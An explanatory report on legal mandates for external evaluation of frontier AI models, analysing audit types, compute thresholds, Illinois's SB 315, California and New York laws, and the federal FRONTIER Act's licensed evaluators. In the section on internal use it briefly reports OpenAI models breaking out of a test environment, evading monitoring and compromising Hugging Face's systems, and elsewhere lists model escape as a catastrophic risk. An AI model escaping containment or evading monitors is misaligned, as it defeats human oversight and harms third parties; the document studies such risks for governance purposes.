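# Making external evaluation of frontier AI models mandatory: licensing, conditions on compute, and audit laws

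## What external evaluation is and what a legal mandate must settle

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is among the most capable yet built. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. Most US laws and bills instead use the amount of computation used to train the model. The company that trains a model is its developer.

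Legislators single these models out because of catastrophic risk. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the kinds of incident that count: expert-level help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

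External evaluation is any examination of a frontier AI model, or of its developer, by a body outside the developer. Most of it is now voluntary for developers. A government that wants to make it mandatory must first decide which kind to require, because the term covers three different activities.

### Model testing, compliance audits and adequacy assessments

In model testing, evaluators work directly with the model. They give it problems in virology or computer intrusion to find out what it can do, and test how well its safeguards hold by trying to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse.

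A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law or its own safety framework (its published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk) requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy assessment, in which an outsider judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the risk. Some outsiders already attempt adequacy assessments from public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks item by item. It gave one developer 50% on replication by third parties because the company promised to publish material from its tests but did not require anyone outside to repeat them. Complying fully with its framework would not raise the developer's score.

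Suppose a developer's framework requires only that staff put fifty multiple-choice biology questions to the model before each release and file the score. Staff do this every time and keep perfect records, so a compliance auditor finds nothing wrong. A tester who spends a week with the same model finds that it can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. An adequacy assessor points out that no score, however alarming, would have stopped the release. All three reports are accurate. Conversely, a developer with a strict framework could fail its compliance audit for filing one review late, even though its model is harmless.

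A bill that demands an "independent audit" without further detail could mean very different things. If the audit only checks whether developers follow their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to promise less, since a vaguer framework is easier to follow. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards are already often too vague to give outsiders much to verify.

### Testing by agreement

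Both government institutes and private organisations carry out voluntary evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with five developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The best-known private evaluator is METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do.

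Brundage and colleagues surveyed external evaluation as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and a few had early access. Developers negotiated confidential contracts case by case and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators examined a model once, though companies kept changing it afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently. The specialised workforce probably numbered a few hundred people.

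Little had changed by September 2026. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report that before release, outsiders still mostly test models through an API, a remote interface that lets one program send requests to another. They describe two exceptions from that year. One METR employee spent three weeks probing Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a team from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI after a security incident.

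Developers' own policies leave external evaluation to the developers' discretion. OpenAI's policy provides for independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's provides for it "as appropriate". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the selection of external reviewers and the timing and extent of their access, but Anthropic writes the policy itself and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

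Voluntary evaluation is still useful, since the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release, as Brundage and colleagues record. But a public body has little to examine without a developer's cooperation. New York launched a state testing programme in November 2026 whose researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

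### Why some want a mandate and others resist one

The case for making external evaluation mandatory begins with competition. Evaluation takes staff time and may reveal something embarrassing, so a developer that accepts it takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues add a legal risk, since a court can order the disclosure of what an evaluator found. A voluntary system can therefore leave developers that cooperate worse off than those that refuse. Requiring every frontier developer to undergo evaluation would remove that disadvantage.

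Voluntary commitments also give way under pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Coming from a developer that lobbies for AI safety laws, this is a direct argument for a duty that applies to all developers. Hatheway concludes more broadly that a safety regime cannot depend on who happens to be chief executive.

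Opponents doubt that evaluation methods are ready. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability, the trade association TechNet called mandatory third-party audits premature, and others objected that auditors had no accepted standards to apply. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises both sides. The objection still has merit. Brundage and colleagues describe standards as nascent, note that test questions can leak into training data, and find that attempts to break a model's safeguards depend heavily on the tester's skill. A weak evaluation can also do harm, since the public may take a clean report as proof of safety.

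In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly compliance audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. By September the audit requirement had been removed, one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Delaying a mandate also has a drawback, because few firms seem likely to train frontier auditors before anyone has to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the dilemma for governments, which may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

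The cost objection is weaker for the largest companies than for smaller developers. In its comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce put an AI audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A frontier audit may well cost more, but half a million dollars is only 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Homewood and colleagues point out that some of the expense stays the same however narrow the review. Fixed costs favour incumbents, hence the fear that a mandate would entrench the large firms it was meant to discipline.

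External evaluation can also expose secrets, such as how a company protects its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count covers many kinds of business, so it is weak evidence of how often vetted evaluators leak. Charnock and colleagues argue that supervised work on the developer's premises can be safer than remote access because the developer need not send credentials over the internet, though they concede that visitors may overhear information they don't need for the evaluation.

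### Three routes to compulsion

Governments can compel evaluation in three main ways. Under licensing, no one may train, use or release a model without government permission, and an evaluation is part of the application. Under a compute-access condition, suppliers may sell chips or rent out computing power only to customers that meet a stated requirement. Under an audit duty, the law requires developers to have their models evaluated but leaves them free to release the models unless it adds a further sanction.

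One bill can combine these approaches. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and made operators of large computing clusters assess whether a customer meant to train a model the bill covered.

A government can license the model, which controls what the developer may do, or the evaluator, which controls who may carry out the evaluation. A country can have one kind of licence without the other. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft federal bill, promoted by Anthropic in 2026, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically, but a developer would need no permission to release a model. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it,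 and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the release.

### Four questions for any mandate

A legal mandate must settle what triggers an evaluation and when it takes place. The trigger might be the model's size, the developer's revenue, a planned release, a set date or an accident. An evaluator who starts after the release can still find faults, but can no longer prevent the first harm.

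A legal mandate must settle who may evaluate models. Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, specialist evaluators such as METR, security auditors and law firms, and suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, arguing that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. With any of these evaluators, it also matters who chooses and pays them.

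A legal mandate must settle what the evaluator may see. Access can be limited to the model's inputs and outputs, or it can extend to the model's weights and internal activity and to company documents and staff. How much access an evaluator needs depends on the kind of evaluation. A tester can learn a good deal from outputs, but a compliance auditor who may read only published documents cannot tell whether staff followed them.

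A mandate must also settle what happens after a bad result, which might be publication, a report to the company's board or to a regulator, a fine, a delay or a ban. Hatheway holds that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That goes slightly too far, since insurers and large customers may act on a published finding, but a developer can ignore a confidential one with little consequence.

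### The 10^26 threshold

A compute threshold is a set total of the additions and multiplications used to train a model. US frontier laws commonly set it at 10^26 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach that total, and 20,000 such chips would take about two months. The measure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins and because, as the research group Epoch AI notes, training compute is a useful proxy for capability.

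A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two public models above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. It put the number above the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 30 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

A training-compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports a concern that developers will tune models to fall just under the threshold without making them safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that regulators rely on compute totals that developers report themselves.

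Laws add revenue or spending thresholds mainly to spare small firms. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. For SB 53, the Assembly committee first proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million a year, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but has less revenue than that need not publish a safety framework, and its public report on each new model can be more basic. It must still report critical safety incidents to the state. As a result, two companies with equally dangerous models can have very different duties. Newsom made a related complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

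### Internal use before release

Many rules take effect when a developer releases a model to the public. By then, the developer's staff may have used it for weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and broader permissions, including to change code or launch training runs.

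Charnock and colleagues recount how, during internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their closed test environment, evaded monitoring and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluation timed to public release could have come too late to prevent this. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued eighteen months earlier for testing models' capabilities sooner. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding back releases may even make matters worse, because a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react to the technology's capabilities.

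Moving the trigger earlier is difficult. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a model can pass gradually from experiment to daily work, with no single moment when a rule could take effect, and that staff may keep modifying it throughout. Definitions also create gaps. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but it defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model kept in-house.

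SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act cover internal use. Both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and to send the state confidential summaries of internal risks, normally every quarter. Neither statute defines "extensively". Officials receive the summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries against what happens inside the company.

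## Illinois: a yearly audit required by statute

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which made Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as very similar apart from the audit requirement.

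The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. The companies may prefer one state template to several, and they may also have noticed how much control the audit clause leaves them.

### Who must hire an auditor, and from when

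The duty applies to a "large frontier developer". The Act defines this as a company that trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10^26 operations (the usual threshold) and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the operations total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by treating later training as a separate project. The company need not be based in Illinois. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) interprets the law as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use.

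The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. But the Illinois duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on the same day, so an auditor who begins work that January will have no earlier year of compliance with it to examine. A developer must retain an auditor every year and publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report.

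The audit schedule does not depend on when models are released. A developer audited each autumn can release a model in winter and have it on the market for most of a year before an auditor examines how the company handled it. By the time of release, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its own assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

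### What the auditor checks

The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains most of the developer's safety duties. A developer must publish a framework that covers ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. It must follow the framework, review it yearly and publish a justification for any material change. Section 10 also requires the transparency reports and regular summaries of internal risks for the state's emergency management agency, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

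Incident reporting falls under a different section of the Act, so an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework's procedures for responding to incidents, but need not check whether it had reported a particular incident to the state within the required 72 hours. This may be a drafting mistake, because the Act also lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal regime, if the state designates one, and requires that regime's audits to cover incident reporting.

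This is a compliance audit. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the developer's thresholds are appropriate. The framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten matters, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer could pass the audit without any outside testing if its framework promised such testing only when feasible and it decided that testing was never feasible.

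Assessing the developer's internal controls calls for more judgement than the rest of the audit. The assessment must be detailed and must cover whether the senior staff responsible for the controls have real authority. If the head of safety can object to a launch but cannot delay it, an auditor could report this even if every form was in order. The recommendations the Act requires are narrower, since they concern how the developer can better ensure compliance.

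The rest of the report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also set out the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same missed safety review.

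### Who may carry out the audit

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier-model safety. The firm need not have examined an AI developer before, so an accounting firm that has subcontracted specialists could qualify. The audit must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which the Act does not list.

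No public body approves the choice of auditor. James and Chase Malackowski note in their Korea Times article that the Act provides for no licence, certification or registry of auditors and no board to discipline them. The state attorney general could perhaps argue in court that work by an unqualified firm does not count as the required audit, but only after the audit was finished.

The Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Owning shares in the developer would clearly disqualify an auditor. It is less clear whether a large consulting contract would, because the Act does not define "financial interest".

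The Malackowskis go further and argue that the statute forbids the research relationships many specialist evaluators have with developers, but the text does not support so broad a reading. An evaluator that studies a company's models without payment has no obvious financial interest in the company, and excluding such groups would remove much of the expertise that the competence test is meant to ensure. The Malackowskis also founded an AI assurance company, AIQA Global, which would benefit if fewer auditors qualified.

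The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to please the developer, even though its pay cannot depend on the audit's result. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raises this kind of conflict in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), pointing out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine.

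### What the auditor may see

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. "Materials" clearly covers documents and records, but the clause does not mention the model, its weights or interviews with staff. An auditor might argue that it needs these, and the developer might reply that records are enough to show whether it followed a written framework. The Act has no procedure for settling such a dispute. The auditor's best recourse is its report, which must describe the information it reviewed and so can show what was missing.

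For security, developers may also require the auditor to read documents on their premises and sign confidentiality terms, and may forbid taking notes or copying or keeping material. There are good reasons for these rules, since the files may describe how a company guards its weights. But according to the Malackowskis, one feature of every mature auditing profession is documentation that another professional can reproduce. An auditor could hardly provide that without notes, and the Act does not explain how limits on note-taking fit with its requirement to follow accepted auditing standards.

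### What the state receives

The auditor delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

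No provision of the Act explicitly gives a state body the right to that full report. The clause on official access entitles the agency and the attorney general to the report "with redactions, upon request", which adds little to the copy they already receive. The Act also exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold one, but the exemption does not let officials demand it. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain it during a lawsuit. When deciding whether to sue, however, the attorney general may have only the version that the potential defendant redacted.

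The Act does not require auditors to warn officials of imminent danger, whereas the draft federal bill that Anthropic promoted does. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the Act provides no way for an auditor who foresees one to raise it outside the audit report. The Act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees and do not mention its auditors.

### Penalties and the limits of enforcement

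A developer that fails to get audited or to publish the report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the audit requirement covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

A critical report does not itself lead to a penalty, and no official can block a release because of it. It can lead to a penalty indirectly, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework also violates the Act, and an auditor's list of deviations would be useful evidence. A developer that published a favourable summary of a damning report would also risk a penalty, since the Act penalises misleading statements about compliance. These provisions give the audit some force, but they also strengthen the incentive to write a framework that is easy to follow, although a developer that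 loosens an existing framework must publish its reasons.

One clause of the Act requires large frontier developers to register, but does not require any evaluation. Starting on January 1, 2027, these companies must file a disclosure statement every year and pay a fee before they can build, release or run frontier models in Illinois. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the agency no power to refuse a statement on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

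### Why California and New York require no audit

California nearly required audits with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required third-party audits of the safeguards that developers had to put in place before release (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, recall that critics objected to the bill's new liability for harms, its requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and its rules on identifying cloud-computing customers. They do not list audits among the objections. The audit requirement seems to have failed as part of a much broader bill, so the veto is weak evidence that auditing itself was unacceptable.

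SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was deliberately lighter and left companies to fill in the details of many requirements as good practice developed. The Assembly committee's attempt to add audits from 2030 failed before the final vote. According to MultiState, advocates in New York also pushed for an audit requirement, but it was left out of the RAISE Act.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat outside evaluation as something to disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties in their frameworks and to state in their transparency reports whether third-party evaluators were involved, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act, signed in December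 2025 and about to take effect, uses the same core template after its amendment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that never uses outside evaluators can comply with either law by accurately disclosing that.

Those who have studied these laws disagree about whether disclosure is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust outside verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

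The advocacy group has the stronger argument on enforcement. Officials who see only what a company publishes will usually need a whistleblower or an accident to learn that the company has broken its promises. An audit like Illinois's holds a developer to its own framework and prescribes no technical method, so Bailey's point about prescriptive rules, though sound, does not count against it. Illinois shows that a state can add verification without writing the safety rules itself, though redaction may reduce the benefit.

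### The objection that audit standards do not exist

The main industry objection arose in California over AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors' quality. She warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's account of the hearing. Rob Ellerveld, head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, replied that businesses would not work without audited financial statements.

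Bennett's description of the field is largely accurate. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* acknowledges that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, is voluntary. The framework covers how organisations should manage risk, not how an outsider should audit them. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

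This is a serious problem for model testing, where a poor test can miss a dangerous ability. Compliance auditors have an easier task because the developer's framework supplies the criteria, and the Malackowskis note that large accounting firms already know how to audit an organisation against a stated set of controls. But if the framework is vague and requires only "appropriate" testing, auditors can't use any auditing standard to determine how much testing that means.

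The legislature changed AB 1405 considerably before Newsom signed it in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators moved the start of registration from 2027 to 2029, allowing time for standards to develop. They also exempted licensed accountants from some of the reporting and independence rules, on certain conditions. Other changes weakened the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit and a general rule against relationships that would impair independence.

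A companion law, SB 813, addresses the missing standards more directly. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and write procedures for suspending organisations over conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping or cybersecurity lapses. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, the legislature has told a commission to recommend how to license such auditors, the Transparency Coalition reports.

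SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire one of these vetted organisations. It offers a modest incentive by letting a court that hears a claim of harm caused by an AI system treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. Developers in Illinois will have to hire auditors, but no one will have vetted those auditors. The Illinois duty begins on the day by which California must publish its criteria. An auditor could cite a California designation as proof of competence, but the Illinois Act does not require one.

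Supporters of the Illinois approach answer the objection by arguing that standards follow demand. In The Korea Times, the Malackowskis describe how Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment that was burning down buildings. The Chicago Board of Trade had earlier set common grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. After the crash of 1929, the federal securities laws brought independence rules and documented methods to financial auditing.

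These examples support the reply only in part. The first two arose from commercial need, without a statutory duty to be inspected. In the third, by the Malackowskis' own account, Congress decided who was qualified to do the checking, which Illinois did not do. The Malackowskis also hold that in each case the profession formed around an existing way of measuring. If they are right, a legal duty can bring in money to develop standards but cannot guarantee that good ones will be ready by 2028. Early audits may still be useful because they will show which promises in developers' frameworks are too vague to check.

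### Proposals to strengthen verification in California

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues published in November 2026, explains the approach behind SB 53. Under this approach, companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem," ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They see SB 53 as a first step, valuable mainly for producing evidence for later policy, including federal policy.

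Eight days later Newsom released recommendations that go much further. He had convened an expert group under an executive order in September that included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards under the recommendations. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency.

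This would add much of what the Illinois audit lacks. Evaluators would examine models as well as records and start before release, and a developer could no longer pass by following its own weak framework. The shortage of reliable tests would also become much more urgent, since a flawed test could then hold back a safe model or clear a dangerous one. The proposals are not yet law, and in 2025 the same legislature dropped even a yearly compliance audit.

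## The FRONTIER Act: a US bill that would license the evaluators

Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, but the auditors will not be licensed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to retain a federally licensed private evaluator, called an independent verification organization (IVO), to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Developers would still not need permission to release a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026.

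The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Its authors split it up because the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft already included IVOs, which CAISI would have licensed. Some in industry objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill keeps the IVOs but gives licensing to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

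The non-profit Fathom (2026) says it developed the independent verification model, under which the government sets one public standard and licenses competing private evaluators to apply it. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2019, in which private regulators compete to achieve outcomes the government sets. California's SB 813 uses the same name for the evaluators it will designate but doesn't require any developer to hire one, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to do so.

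### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | External evaluation required |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
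| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing adequacy assessment by an IVO |

The revenue threshold for the audit is less than $17 million a year on average, compared with $500 million in Illinois. A company that spends heavily on training before it has many customers could therefore have to be audited under the federal bill years before Illinois would require an audit. But a developer must meet both conditions. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would not have to be audited, however capable its models, though it would have to report critical safety incidents.

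The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise but not lower them. Raising them would make sense if ordinary models grow past 10^26 operations without becoming dangerous. But if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### A stronger version of the Illinois audit

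The yearly compliance audit closely follows Illinois's, often word for word. The auditor must meet the same tests of competence and independence and, as in Illinois, decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework.

Three differences make the federal audit stronger. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not make its audit easier by promising very little. The auditor's right of access would extend to personnel and systems, whereas the Illinois Act mentions only materials. A developer that fails to comply would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation.

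Officials would probably also see more. A developer that redacts a document before publishing it must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, and this rule appears to cover audit reports. But another clause gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on frontier AI auditing, supports the bill but wants its auditing provisions clarified, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The conflict between these two clauses would be a good one to clarify first.

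### Getting and losing an evaluator licence

An organisation that wants to become an IVO must file a plan with the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the benchmarks and methods the applicant would use to judge a developer's safeguards, and how it would update those benchmarks and methods as models change. It also covers how the applicant would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it, and lists the qualifications of staff and any subcontractors.

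Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend safeguards but cannot make a developer adopt them. In practice, the Under Secretary would presumably ask whether the applicant's methods are good enough to find serious problems.

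OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by having applicants propose methods, so Congress need not write them into law. The Under Secretary would still have to judge the proposals without an accepted standard, although the bill provides for panels of experts on particular risks to advise on licences.

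The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence for any of several reasons, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence, a breach of the IVO's statutory duties, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to achieve acceptable mitigation.

This last ground has an exception for an IVO whose advice the developer ignored. Suppose an IVO reports that a model's filters against questions about biological weapons are weak and recommends better ones, but the developer does nothing and the model later helps someone make a weapon. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that its recommendation would have been adequate and that the failure came from the developer's inaction rather than any fault in the assessment.

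The exception rewards evaluators for reporting problems in writing. It may also encourage them to recommend every safeguard they can think of, since a long list protects them if something goes wrong later. Developers, however, may favour an IVO that recommends little. The threat of revocation helps to counter this, but the Under Secretary may not discover that an IVO was too lenient until after an accident.

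Other sanctions against a careless IVO are weak. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly mislead the government but sets no civil penalty for doing so. After a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO that had approved the model involved. This immunity may be necessary to attract evaluators, since few firms could insure against a catastrophe, but it leaves the licence as the main means of disciplining them.

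The rules on conflicts of interest are also less definite for IVOs, which developers select themselves, than for compliance auditors. The bill limits an auditor's financial interests and pay, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days.

### What an IVO may see

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. A developer that refuses risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO may refer the refusal to the US attorney general, who can also seek a court order, whereas an Illinois auditor has no comparable remedy.

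The bill does not state whether this access includes the model's weights. The word "systems" might cover them, but the part of the bill that restricts state laws lists models, weights, training data and source code separately, so a developer could argue that Congress would have named weights here too if it had meant to include them. An IVO might have to win that argument before it could examine a model's internal activity.

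Developers may impose tighter security rules on compliance auditors than on IVOs. They may set the same limits for auditors that Illinois allows, including on taking notes and keeping documents, to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Rules for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and may protect only trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

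A total ban on keeping documents would also conflict with the bill's record-keeping clause, which requires an IVO to keep its unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Those records would let another expert check how the IVO reached its conclusions.

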